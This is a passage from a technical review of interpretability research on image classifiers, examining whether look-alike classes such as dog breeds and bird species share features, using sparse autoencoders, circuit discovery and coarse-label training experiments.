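Such counts also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several types on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. It scored how well single features matched single classes, where 1 means that a feature is active for every photograph of a class and for no other photographs. One type, SpaDE, reached 1 for the English springer spaniel, while the scores for two other types varied widely between classes. But the springer is the only dog in Imagenette, so a feature for dogs in general would also score 1. Researchers need a set with several breeds to tell whether a feature responds to springers or to all dogs.

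### Ten breeds and two dictionaries

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) used ten randomly chosen ImageNet dog breeds to compare a dictionary trained on DINOv2's activations with one trained on what they call centroids. Centroids describe how part of a network responds to small changes in its input.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a block has two inputs and two outputs, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 0), both outputs are positive. A small increase in x₁ raises their total by 2 + 1 = 3 times that increase, and a small increase in x₂ changes it by −1 + 1 = 0, so the centroid is (3, 0). At (5, 1), the outputs are several times larger, but the centroid is still (3, 0) because both are still positive. At (0, 1), the first output is zero and the centroid changes to (1, 1). The centroid thus depends on which units are on,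 while the activations also depend on how strongly they are on. (In DINOv2, units switch on gradually, so the distinction is less sharp.)

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers divided the photographs of the ten breeds into a training set and a test set.

2. They recorded activations and centroids at the last block of DINOv2 that processes each image patch separately, and trained a TopK autoencoder on each.

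3. For each dictionary, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to name the breed from the active features. They measured its accuracy on the test photographs.

4. They picked a test photograph and found the six others whose active features were most similar, using the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.

The probe was more accurate on the test photographs with the centroid dictionary, as it had been in an earlier experiment on Imagenette. The six nearest photographs showed the same breed as the original with both dictionaries, but the dogs consistently held their heads in the same position only with the centroid dictionary. This second finding comes from a small selection of pictures, and the researchers don't report how often it holds across the test set.

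Both dictionaries therefore contain features that distinguish breeds, and the centroid dictionary seems to describe head position as well. The nearest photographs don't show whether breeds share the head-position features, because they were all of the same breed. The network could combine a breed feature with a pose feature that all ten breeds use, or it could have separate features for "pug looking left" and "pointer looking left". Both possibilities fit the results equally well. A better test would leave out the other pug photographs and check whether a pug looking left is closest to other breeds looking left.

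The matching breeds don't show that most features are breed-specific either. Suppose every photograph activates 32 features, 20 of which are the same for all dogs. Two dogs of different breeds that share only those 20 have a Jaccard similarity of 20/44 = 0.45. If two pugs share six more, their similarity is 26/38 = 0.68. Pugs would always be nearest to other pugs, even though most of their active features are common to every breed.

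Walker and colleagues argue that centroids are better than activations at showing which features a network uses. In a separate experiment, they coloured pictures of clothing and varied how closely the colour matched the label. A probe could read the colour from the network's activations even when the colour was random and so useless for the task, but it could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour helped to predict the label.

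If the same holds for the dogs, head position affects how DINOv2 processes the image. However, the dog centroids describe only one block, and DINOv2 did not learn to name ImageNet classes. A classifier might use head position to interpret the shape of a snout, or discard that information. QPM, the classifier with 50 features, made errors when a dog's pose hid the shape of its head, which suggests that pose matters for telling some breeds apart.

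### Gulls, kingfishers and aircraft

Activation counts for birds are scarce, but Chatzoudis and colleagues report them for two features of a CLIP dictionary on CUB. They describe one as a feature for gull-like birds, with a grey upper side and white underside, and the other as one for a pale throat and dark eyes. The table shows how often photographs of some species activated each feature.

| Species | Gull feature active (%) | Species | Throat feature active (%) |
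|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 97 | Ringed kingfisher | 60 |
| California gull | 90 | White-breasted kingfisher | 40 |
| Mallard | 77 | Belted kingfisher | 30 |
| Least tern | 77 | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23 |
| Horned puffin | 53 | Green kingfisher | 17 |

The gull feature is good evidence that CLIP represents many bird species with a common feature. It was active in at least 70% of the photographs for each of ten species, seven of them with "gull" in their names, and almost never for warblers, buntings or hummingbirds. It is less certain what the feature responds to, because it was active for mallards, which do not look much like gulls, and for some pelicans and mergansers. All these birds live near water, so the feature may respond partly to the sea or a lake in the photograph.

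Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the throat feature as shared by unrelated species, but four of its top five species are kingfishers. Activation in 17% or 23% of photographs is also weak evidence that a species depends on the feature. Counting any activation would show far more sharing than requiring the feature to be active in half of a species' photographs.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced PatchSAE, a related method that uses such class-by-class information to change a model's predictions. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe PatchSAE as improving accuracy by masking dictionary features according to class. Masking tests whether changing the selected features affects classification, which counting activations does not.

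Features for aircraft, another set of look-alike classes, can be much more specific. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network to distinguish 70 aircraft families, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on its last stage. Sharma examined the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each of eight hand-picked features. For three features, all 50 patches came from a single family. One of these three responded mainly to rear landing gear, but only on the Boeing 737. The least specific of the eight responded mainly to the fairings under the wings, and 36% of its patches came from its most common family, the Airbus A330.

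These figures probably overstate how specific the features are. A typical family has only about 14 test photographs, so 50 patches from one family must often include several from the same photograph. Looking only at the strongest activations can also miss weaker responses to other aircraft, a problem O'Mahony and colleagues warned about for units. The eight features are too few to show how common sharing is among the thousands of others.

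Sharma also tested whether the classifier depended on these features. Setting one to zero everywhere in the image lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. Blurring the area around the patch where the feature was most active changed the prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. The features therefore marked parts of the image that mattered to the prediction, but other information from those parts was enough to preserve it when one feature was removed.

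### How one shared feature can become fifty

A feature that looks specific to the Boeing 737 or the pug may be part of a broader feature that the dictionary has split into several. This is called feature splitting, and it becomes more likely as the dictionary grows.

Suppose a network represents each photograph of a dog as the sum of one of ten breed directions and one of five head-position directions. All 15 directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary could store each direction as a separate feature. Each photograph would then activate two features at strength 1, and all ten breeds would share the five head-position features.

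A larger dictionary could store every combination, such as "pug looking left", as one of 50 features. Each photograph would activate a single feature at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger one has a lower sparsity penalty because the sum of feature activations falls from 2 to 1.41. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but combining two features into one lets another feature be active. A researcher who counted the classes that activate each feature would find five features shared by all ten breeds in the first dictionary and none in the second, although the network was the same.

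Good reconstruction is not enough to determine how many features a dictionary should have. Olson and colleagues found similar trends in reconstruction error for dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the layer they were trained on. Sharma's dictionary is about 11 times as large as its layer, and Stevinson and colleagues used one 64 times as large in a preliminary analysis of CLIP. A feature that seems specific to one class in the largest of these dictionaries might be shared by several classes in the smallest.

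When a shared feature splits into breed-specific ones, their directions remain similar. In the example, "pug looking left" and "pointer looking left" have a cosine of 0.5 because half of each feature's squared length comes from the shared head position. Two features that differ in both breed and position have a cosine of 0. A researcher can therefore look for groups of breed-specific features with similar directions, then train a smaller dictionary to see whether they merge. For the Boeing 737, this would mean comparing the direction of its landing-gear feature with those of landing-gear features for other aircraft.

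## Overlapping circuits for two corgi breeds

A sparse autoencoder describes one layer of a network at a time. Two corgi breeds could activate the same dictionary feature in that layer and still depend on different connections before and after it. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) compared the connections themselves. They used a method called Vi-CD to search a Vision Transformer for each class's circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to recognise the class. They then measured how far the circuits overlap between classes, including the Pembroke and Cardigan Welsh corgis.

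### Components that add to a common stream

A Vision Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image. Two kinds of component update these lists in every layer. Attention heads move information between patches, for example from a patch that shows an ear to one that shows a snout. An MLP block, which is a small network of ordinary units, then processes each patch separately. Both add their output to the lists instead of overwriting them, so the lists are a running total, called the residual stream:

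stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The input to any component is therefore a sum of contributions, one from the original image and one from each earlier component. Żukowska and colleagues treat each contribution as a connection. To keep the search manageable, they give all the heads in a layer the same input, which leaves about 2,000 connections in ViT-B, a standard model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

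Comparing connections gives finer detail than comparing units. For example, an attention head that responds to pointed ears might feed two later MLP blocks, only one of which helps to recognise corgis. Removing the head would affect both blocks, but cutting its connection to one block would leave the other connection intact.

### Replacing connections one at a time

Vi-CD finds a circuit through activation patching, which means replacing part of a network's activity on one image with its activity on another. The procedure for one class is as follows:

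1. The researchers take 128 photographs of the class that the network classifies correctly.

2. They pair each photograph with a copy in which software has cut out the object and painted plausible background over the gap. The copy of a Pembroke on a lawn shows only the lawn.

3. They run both versions through the network and record what every component adds to the stream.

4. They replace one connection's value with its value from the painted-over copy. If the class's logit hardly changes, the replacement stays. If the logit changes by more than a set threshold, they restore the original value.

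5. They repeat this for the other connections. Those that still have their original values at the end form the circuit.

For example, an MLP block might receive 2 from the image and 3 from the ear head, for a total of 5. If the head contributes only 1 on the painted-over copy, replacing the value on this connection lowers the block's input to 3. Every other component that takes input from the head still receives the original 3.

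The result depends partly on the order of the tests, because earlier replacements stay in place. If two heads carry the same information about ears, replacing the first does no harm, and the second then becomes essential. The thinned final layer had a similar problem with duplicate units.

To test a finished circuit, Żukowska and colleagues set every connection outside it to its value from the painted-over image and measured how often the network still named the class. On a ViT-B trained with ImageNet's labels, circuits of about 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total, kept near-perfect accuracy. The best competing method estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of testing it, and its circuits needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

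This test uses only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that labelled every corgi "Pembroke" would pass. The search also uses one class's logit at a time, so a snout feature that raises both breeds' logits equally can appear in both circuits even though it doesn't help distinguish the breeds. The method is therefore better suited to finding what the breeds share than what separates them.

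### What counts as a large overlap

Żukowska and colleagues compare circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their connections. Two circuits of 100 connections with 60 in common, for example, score 60/140 = 0.43.

Whether a similarity of 0.43 is high depends on the size of the circuits. If each circuit were a random fraction p of the network's connections, about p² of the connections would be in both circuits and 2p − p² in at least one, so the similarity would be about p / (2 − p).

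| Share of connections in each circuit | Similarity expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 93% | 0.87 |

A similarity of 0.43 is therefore about eight times the chance level for circuits with 10% of the connections, but half the chance level for circuits with 93%.

The upper end of the scale also needs adjusting, because two searches for the same class don't find identical circuits. The researchers extracted 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size shared 75% to 89% of their connections. If the classifier used the same connections for two breeds, their circuits would probably score in this range too, rather than 1.

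Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences between repeats to redundancy, meaning that several partly different sets of connections can do the same job. Sampling must also contribute, since the repeats agreed more closely as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128. Connections that start from attention heads were the least stable.

### The corgis, a revolver and a fish

The comparison between classes used OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. The circuits for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis shared substantially more connections with each other than with the circuits for "revolver" or "tench", a fish. The circuit for "revolver" was most similar to those for "rifle" and "assault rifle" and overlapped little with those for animals.

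Circuits for the same class were distinctly more similar to each other than circuits for different classes were, so the two corgi circuits don't seem to be interchangeable, even though they overlap heavily. The paper plots these similarities as distributions and doesn't state the values in its text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

A second comparison kept only each class's core connections, those found in all 20 searches, and so excluded connections that varied between samples. Dog breeds again shared many more core connections with each other than with unrelated classes, and they formed a visible block when the researchers grouped the classes by similarity.

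This is good evidence that dog breeds share circuits in OpenCLIP, but it covers few breeds. The paper lists its search settings for 20 classes, and nine are dogs: the two corgis, three sizes of poodle, golden retriever, English springer, Brabancon griffon and Mexican hairless. A golden retriever looks very different from a Mexican hairless, so the dog block probably isn't due only to a few pairs of near-identical breeds. None of the 20 classes is a bird, so the experiment can't show whether bird species share circuits with each other or with dogs.

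The settings may also exaggerate the contrast between the corgis and the tench. In OpenCLIP, the threshold for keeping a connection was 0.001 for the tench and about 0.00046 for both corgis. A higher threshold removes more connections, so the tench's circuit is probably smaller. If the tench's circuit had 100 connections and the Pembroke's had 200, their similarity could not exceed 100/200 = 0.5, even if they shared all 100. The zebra and the tabby cat would make a fairer comparison because they had the same threshold as the corgis.

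### Does the result apply to an ImageNet classifier?

OpenCLIP learned from captioned images. Its logit for a class is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one computed from the image and one from the class's name, so it has no final layer with separate weights for each ImageNet class. The names "Pembroke corgi" and "Cardigan corgi" share the word "corgi", which probably makes their lists similar. Connections that raise one logit would then tend to raise the other, even if the dogs looked less alike than they do.

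Shared words can't explain the whole dog block, since "golden retriever" and "Mexican hairless" have none in common. But captions often call a dog just "a dog" or "a corgi", so OpenCLIP was trained directly on the broad categories, while an ImageNet classifier is trained only on the narrow labels. Żukowska and colleagues also extracted circuits from the ImageNet-trained ViT-B, and comparing that model's two corgi circuits would be a more direct test of feature sharing in ImageNet classifiers.

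### Connections that serve every class

Some of the overlap between the two corgi circuits may come from connections that OpenCLIP needs to recognize any object. For example, if each circuit had 100 connections and 50 of them appeared in every class's circuit, the two corgi circuits might share 75 connections, while a corgi circuit and the revolver circuit might share only those 50.

| Pair | Similarity with all connections | Similarity without the 50 general ones |
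|---|---|---|
| Pembroke and Cardigan | 75/125 = 0.60 | 25/75 = 0.33 |
| Pembroke and revolver | 50/150 = 0.33 | 0/100 = 0 |

General connections raise both similarities, but they can't explain why the similarity between the two corgi breeds is higher. They also make it hard to estimate how much of the corgis' circuits is specific to dogs.

Some evidence suggests that general connections are common. In another experiment, Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits that tell two classes apart, using pairs from Imagenette, whose ten classes include a church, a golf ball and a parachute. For every pair, most of the connections in the pair's circuit also appeared in the separate circuits for both classes. The researchers counted a connection for a class if any of the repeated searches had found it, which makes the overlap look larger. Even so, classes with little in common evidently use many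 of the same connections.

Background cues can't explain the corgis' overlap, because Vi-CD excludes them. A lawn appears in both the photograph and the painted-over copy, so replacing a connection that carries only information about the lawn changes nothing. The channels shared by bison and oxen, by contrast, might have responded to snow. But excluding backgrounds also prevents Vi-CD from detecting a misleading background that several breeds share.

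### Similar circuits can work differently

A high overlap doesn't guarantee that two circuits do the same thing, because a few differing components can matter more than all the shared ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives an example from language models, on a task for which researchers had already found a circuit by hand. An automatically selected circuit included at least 90% of that circuit's components but preserved none of the model's performance on the task. On a second task, a circuit selected in the same way preserved 51% of the performance. For the corgis, the small part of the circuits that differs may carry the information about the tail.

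The strongest test of a shared circuit would be to disable the connections common to both corgis and check whether the network gets worse at recognizing both breeds but not the tench. Żukowska and colleagues came closest to this in an experiment on weapon classes. They measured how often OpenCLIP matched harmless photographs to captions into which a benchmark had inserted danger-related words, and used the circuits for three weapon classes to find and suppress weapon-related activity.

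| Connections used | Altered captions matched (%) | With random connections of the same number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | – |
| Assault rifle circuit | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Revolver circuit | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| Rifle circuit | 4.9 | 8.8 |

Suppressing each of the three circuits had nearly the same effect, which is expected if look-alike classes share the important connections. However, suppressing random connections produced about two fifths of the reduction, so a good part of it came from disturbing the network in general. The experiment also suppressed each whole circuit rather than only the connections all three share.

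### One circuit for each of the thousand classes

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) studied AlexNet's circuits for every ImageNet class, including all the dogs and birds. They estimated how much each connection contributes to a class's score, then removed the weakest connections until accuracy fell below a limit. The resulting circuits contained roughly half of the connections and kept 91% of the network's accuracy. Most pairs of classes had highly similar circuits, though some pairs overlapped little. Random circuits of this size would have a similarity of about 0.33, so much of the overlap is weak evidence that two classes are related.

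Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) used a later version of the method in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* and reported the layers separately, which makes the results more informative. They reduced the circuits to 6% of the network. An average circuit kept about 93% of the connections in the first layer, so nearly all classes must use the same ones there. By the sixth layer, it kept only 5.2%.

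A connection in the sixth layer therefore appears in 52 of the 1,000 circuits on average (5.2% × 1,000). The median connection appears in only three, so a minority must appear in far more than 52. For instance, a connection used for every dog breed would appear in at least 118 circuits.

Many connections in the later layers served almost only living things or almost only inanimate ones. Dogs and birds may therefore share connections that AlexNet doesn't use for objects, which bears on the report's third question. But the published summary doesn't separate dogs from birds, so a connection that serves only dogs could count as animate. The researchers have a circuit for every breed and bird class, so they could answer all three questions for AlexNet by grouping those circuits.

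These circuits may leave out some evidence that AlexNet uses. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), accuracy at first rose as the researchers removed connections, and for a typical class it peaked at 188% of the full network's. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between classes. A circuit that is more accurate than the full network has probably lost some evidence against its class, such as a long tail in the case of the Pembroke. The 2026 method addresses this by pruning positive and negative connections separately, but its circuits were still 2% more accurate than the full network.

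### Following one feature through the layers

A circuit for a whole class combines everything the network needs to recognise it, from ears to fur. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead trace individual features in a single photograph. They start from units whose activation on that photograph ranks in the top 1% across the dataset, then look for related units in the next layer. A later unit must pass two tests:

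- Setting the earlier unit to zero must cause an unusually large drop in the later unit's activation.

- The photographs that most strongly activate the earlier unit must also appear among the later unit's top photographs more often than is average for that layer.

The second test resembles Jaccard similarity but divides by the length of one list. If two units share six of their ten top photographs, the score is 6/10 = 0.6, while the Jaccard similarity would be 6/14 = 0.43. The researchers repeat the two tests layer by layer until no more units pass. One photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

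Some of these features link unrelated classes. In ResNet-50, photographs of a daisy and a peacock, one of ImageNet's bird classes, shared a circuit for a pattern that radiates from a centre. Tanks, minibuses and removal vans shared a circuit for wheels. In a network trained on CUB's 200 bird species, Kwon and colleagues traced a feature for red and orange that began with part of the bird and expanded to cover all of it. Many species could share this feature, but the paper doesn't count how many do.

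A similar overlap between unrelated classes may explain why ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black dog breed, as a soccer ball. Setting a circuit related to soccer balls to zero raised the schipperke logit, as did doubling the activations of a circuit related to the dog. Features that breeds share would more naturally lead to confusion with another black dog, so this error has a different source.

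To test whether the circuits affect the network's output, Kwon and colleagues set all the units in them to zero for 100 photographs. ResNet-50's average logit fell from 17.2 to 6.4, but only to 16.1 when they removed the same number of units from outside the circuits. In a CLIP model, removing the circuits lowered accuracy from 62% to 24%, while removing random units lowered it only to 60%. The comparison favours the circuits because they start from highly active units, and removing those should lower performance more than removing less active ones. It also does not test sharing between classes, which would require removing the radiating pattern and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising both daisies and peacocks.

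### Colours in early layers, animals in late ones

Żukowska and colleagues consider their corgi result consistent with *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which studied what single units respond to in four Vision Transformers. A program compared the photographs that activated each unit most with 20,000 common English words and picked the best match. About 320 of the 768 units in each layer had a match close enough to include.

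Colours were the most common labels in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, plants and animals dominated. The number of distinct labels roughly doubled, from fewer than 100 in the early layers. In the first layer of the ImageNet-trained model, 19 units had the label "green". The order was much the same in ResNet-50. This fits the AlexNet circuits, in which almost all classes use the same early connections and then diverge.

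The labels are only indirect evidence of sharing, because Dorszewski and colleagues didn't measure which classes depend on each unit. A single common word can't distinguish a unit for all corgis from one for Cardigan Welsh corgis. The researchers also left out units without a clear label, so they may have missed features that the network stores across many units.

Their results for birds are more informative about how networks separate look-alike classes. They retrained three of the transformers on CUB and labelled the units again. The number of different labels in late layers fell, and the share of colour labels rose. Labels for living things, which include birds, increased only slightly on average. If the networks had built a separate detector for each species, this increase should have been larger, although species names may be too rare for the word list to include them. DINOv2's labels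 hardly changed, yet it was the most accurate of the three on the 200 species, at 87%. It probably learned to distinguish them mainly by recombining features it already had.

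## Training on coarse labels, and carrying dog features over to birds

If ImageNet classifiers, like DINOv2, tell similar classes apart mainly by recombining features they already have, a network trained only to recognise dogs in general should have much of what it needs to tell a pug from a beagle. Researchers can test this by training a network on coarse labels, which merge several fine-grained classes into one, and then checking whether its activations distinguish the original classes. They can also test whether training on dogs helps a network classify birds, as it should if the two groups share features.

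### Breeds without breed labels

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros kept all of ImageNet's training photographs and changed only the labels. They repeatedly merged neighbouring classes in WordNet's tree to get sets of 918, 753, 486, 79 and 9 labels. They made another set, of 127 labels, by cutting the tree at a fixed distance from its root. Then they trained a new AlexNet on each set.

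The set of 127 labels is the most interesting one for dogs and birds because it has a single label for mammals and a single label for birds. Reptiles have several labels, including "gecko" and "chameleon". The network trained on this set therefore learned to give pugs, whales and monkeys the same label, and it never had separate labels for dogs or their breeds.

Huh and colleagues tested whether the network could still tell the original classes apart. For each photograph, they found the others with the most similar activations in a late layer and counted how often these belonged to the same original class. For classes missing from the 127 labels, this accuracy was only about 15% lower than in an AlexNet trained on all 1,000 classes.

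That average could hide a much larger loss for dogs. Only 65 of the 127 labels are original ImageNet classes, so the test covered the other 935, and about 13% of those are dog breeds. If accuracy had fallen by 50% for dogs and by 10% for everything else, the average drop would be about 15%. Training also doesn't explain all of the matches, since Huh and colleagues saw that even a network with random weights tends to place related images near each other. For example, two photographs can be neighbours because both dogs are black or both are lying on grass.

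Huh and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a network trained on all 1,000 labels learns the broader groups. They compared its accuracy at recognising a group with its average accuracy on the classes inside the group. The gap was large for dogs and monkeys, whose classes look alike, and small for instruments and buildings. They took this as a sign that classes with a common visual structure lead a network to more general features. But the gap mostly measures how often the network confuses members of a group, which is only weak evidence of shared features.

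### When merged classes stay apart

A stricter test is whether the original classes form visible clusters without using their names. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tried this on CIFAR-10. They merged its ten classes into five pairs by position in the class list, which put dogs with aeroplanes and birds with horses, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it classified every training image correctly.

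At that stage of training, networks usually show what researchers call neural collapse, in which the last layer's activations for all images with the same label shrink towards a single point. If the collapse were complete, the last layer would no longer distinguish a dog from an aeroplane. Yang and colleagues looked for remaining differences as follows:

1. They reduced the activations for each merged class to two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar images close together.

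2. They split each merged class into two clusters.

3. They used the clusters as labels to train a new linear classifier on the original activations.

4. They scored this classifier against the ten original labels, choosing the assignment of clusters to class names that gave the best result.

The classifier was more than 93% accurate on the test images, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training images. The researchers found the same kind of structure in DenseNet, another convolutional network, but not in the older VGG.

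This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about dog breeds. Dogs and aeroplanes have hardly any features in common that frogs and trucks lack, so a network can recognise the merged class only by detecting dogs and aeroplanes separately, using the features that distinguish them. Yang and colleagues also proved that clusters stay apart in a simple network, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another. Pugs and beagles share too many features to come close to meeting that condition.

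Their own results were weaker for more natural groups. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups, and a ResNet-18 trained on the group labels separated only some of the classes within the groups. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but it separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from the two-wheelers. When the researchers merged the same 100 classes at random, the clusters were much clearer.

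In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) repeated the comparison with ImageNet photographs, using groupings from *BREEDS* that each contain four ImageNet classes. One set has 17 groups of living things, including "dog", and another has 13 broader groups, including "bird" and "mammal". They trained networks on the group labels alone and then clustered the images inside each group. As a control, they randomly reassigned the broader set's 52 classes to its 13 labels.

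The random groups gave clusters that matched the original classes much better, in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network can learn a merged label either by using features that all the classes in the group share, or by learning separate features for each class and combining them afterwards. With a random group, the network mostly has to learn separate features. With a natural group such as "dog", it can also use shared features, and the weak clusters suggest that networks do so, at least in part.

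The clusters were weak. In a preliminary test with VGG-16 on the 17 groups of living things, their purity was 36%. Purity is the accuracy you would get by labeling every image in a cluster with the cluster's most common class. With 50 photographs of each of four classes, four random clusters of equal size would score about 31%. The 36% figure covers all 17 groups, so the four dog breeds may have scored higher or lower.

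The accuracy on the group labels also differed:

| Network | Natural groups (%) | Random groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 88.3 |
| VGG-16 | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| Vision Transformer | 81.3 | 72.6 |

The photographs and the number of labels are the same in both columns, so natural groups are easier for networks. Shared features would explain this, since a network that has learned "snout" from one mammal can use it for another. But the scoring also favors natural groups, because confusing two look-alike classes doesn't count as an error when they have the same label.

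A network can produce poor clusters and still represent the differences between breeds. Clustering finds whatever varies most between images, and among dogs that may be pose or background. A clustering method could miss a small but consistent difference in snout length that a classifier trained with breed names could easily find. Nguyen and Kornblith similarly found that the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer rose almost steadily with depth, while cluster quality went up and down. Repeated training runs on natural groups also produced very different clusters, even when the scores were nearly the same.

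The result from Huh and colleagues is therefore compatible with this one. A network trained on coarse labels probably keeps a lot of information about breeds, but its activations are not organised by breed.

### Common and rare features

In theory, training on coarse labels could leave breed-specific features almost unlearned. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analysed a simplified setting in which every group has one common feature and every class within it has one feature of its own. Some patches of an image contain the common feature, some contain the class feature, and the rest are noise. Hard images lack the common feature, as in a close-up of a cat's fur that leaves out the ears.

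When 118 breeds all have the label "dog", the common feature appears in every dog photograph, while the pug's own feature appears in one out of 118. Each appearance strengthens the units that detect the feature, so the detectors for the common feature grow roughly 118 times as fast. Once the common detectors are strong enough to classify nearly every photograph, there is almost no error left to correct, and the pug detectors stop growing while they are still weak.

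Breed labels remove this imbalance. In photographs labelled "pug", the pug's own feature is as frequent as the common one, and the detectors for both grow at similar rates. Hong and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a two-layer network trained on coarse labels makes few mistakes on easy images but many on hard ones, even after the longest practical training. The same network trained on fine labels makes few mistakes on either.

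Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for dogs. The first is that a feature belongs either to the whole group or to a single class. In reality, many features are shared by some breeds but not all. If 40 of the 118 breeds have pointed ears, the ears appear in about a third of the dog photographs, and by the same reasoning their detectors would grow only about three times more slowly than those for the common feature. A network trained on the label "dog" might then learn ears, coat length and colour reasonably well, and combinations of these would separate many breeds. This could be why Huh and colleagues found so much more than the theory predicts.

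The other assumption is that every class has its own units. In the model, the "poodle" units and the "golden retriever" units learn the common dog feature separately. The theory can therefore explain why fine labels lead to more features, but it can't show that two breeds come to share a unit.

Hong and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on real photographs. They trained a Vision Transformer on the full ImageNet database, with labels merged to different degrees, and then trained it further on the usual 1,000 classes. The more labels the first stage had, the more accurate the final network was.

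A second experiment trained a ResNet to sort photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist 2021 into 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the labels in the first stage of training became finer, up to nearly 1,000 labels, and rose again beyond that. More labels did not help by themselves, since assigning images to classes at random gave the worst results of any method the researchers tried. Labels from automatic clustering worked better when each cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups. Finer labels seem to help when they lead the network to learn properties that also matter for the broad groups, as one would expect if the classes and the groups rely on some of the same features.

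### Do breed labels help a network recognise dogs?

The theory implies that a network should get better at telling dogs from cats if it learns the breeds. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, tested this with five dog breeds (basset, Chihuahua, Maltese, Papillon and Pekinese) and five kinds of cat from ImageNet. They trained one network on the labels "dog" and "cat", and another on all ten classes. For the second network, they counted a prediction of any dog breed as "dog".

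The network trained with two labels was 92.68% accurate, and the one trained with ten was 94.67% accurate. Training with ten labels on only 40% of the photographs still gave better accuracy than training with two labels on all of them. If the test set was ImageNet's usual 50 validation photographs per class, the difference between the two networks trained on all the photographs is only about ten photographs out of 500. But other comparisons in the paper also favor fine labels. They raised accuracy at telling fruit from vegetables from 89.65% to 93.15%, though they made no difference on CIFAR-100, where the coarse task already had 20 groups.

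Later work has found limits to this benefit. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) reports that fine labels help only when the training set is small, and that coarse labels are better for small networks. Pirovano's doctoral thesis, *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning*, describes what appear to be the same experiments at greater length, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

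Part of the explanation is a simple identity. When the correct answer is "Pembroke", the loss that a network minimises under fine labels splits into two terms:

−log p(Pembroke) = −log p(dog) − log p(Pembroke | dog)

Here p(dog) is the total probability the network gives to all breeds, and p(Pembroke | dog) is the Pembroke's share of that total. Suppose the network gives 60% to the Pembroke, 35% to other breeds and 5% to everything else. The loss is then 0.51, with 0.05 from the first term and 0.46 from the second, so about nine tenths of it comes from the choice between breeds. If the label were just "dog", the loss would be only 0.05.

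A snout feature with the same weight for every breed can reduce the first term, but it cancels out of the second. To reduce the second term, the network needs features that differ between breeds. Pirovano argues that including the second term helps when there are few photographs for the size of the network. Many settings of the weights would then fit the coarse labels perfectly, and the second term favours those that also separate the breeds. When photographs are plentiful or the network is small, reducing the second term can interfere with reducing the first. In the experiments, networks trained on fine labels began to misclassify more of their own training images at the coarse level as the training set grew.

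Whether fine labels help also depends on how the classes are grouped. Pirovano took cats, dogs, cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 and paired them in different ways:

- With cats and dogs against cars and trucks, networks trained on all four labels never did better than those trained on two.

- With cats and trucks against dogs and cars, networks trained on four labels were consistently better.

In the first case, a network can sort the images by paws and wheels, so it doesn't need to learn to tell cats from dogs. In the second, it can't sort them without learning this. Pirovano's experiment on eight kinds of clothing and accessories, which tried all 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four, is consistent with this. Fine labels raised accuracy by up to 3.5% for the divisions that were hardest to learn, and by little or nothing for the easiest, which separated shoes and bags from clothes.

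Chen and colleagues found that fine labels helped in separating dogs from cats, even though that is also a natural division. The amount of data can't fully explain the disagreement. Their dog-and-cat network had about 54 weights per training photograph, while Pirovano's network for the four CIFAR-10 classes had about 92 when it trained on 1,000 images. That higher ratio should have favoured fine labels even more.

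Depth is a more likely reason. Pirovano's networks have a single hidden layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used 18 layers. A deep network can learn a feature for ears once and use it to tell breeds apart and to tell dogs from cats. A single layer that works directly on pixels has much less opportunity to do this. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by repeating the dog and cat experiment with networks of increasing depth.

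### Telling dogs from birds

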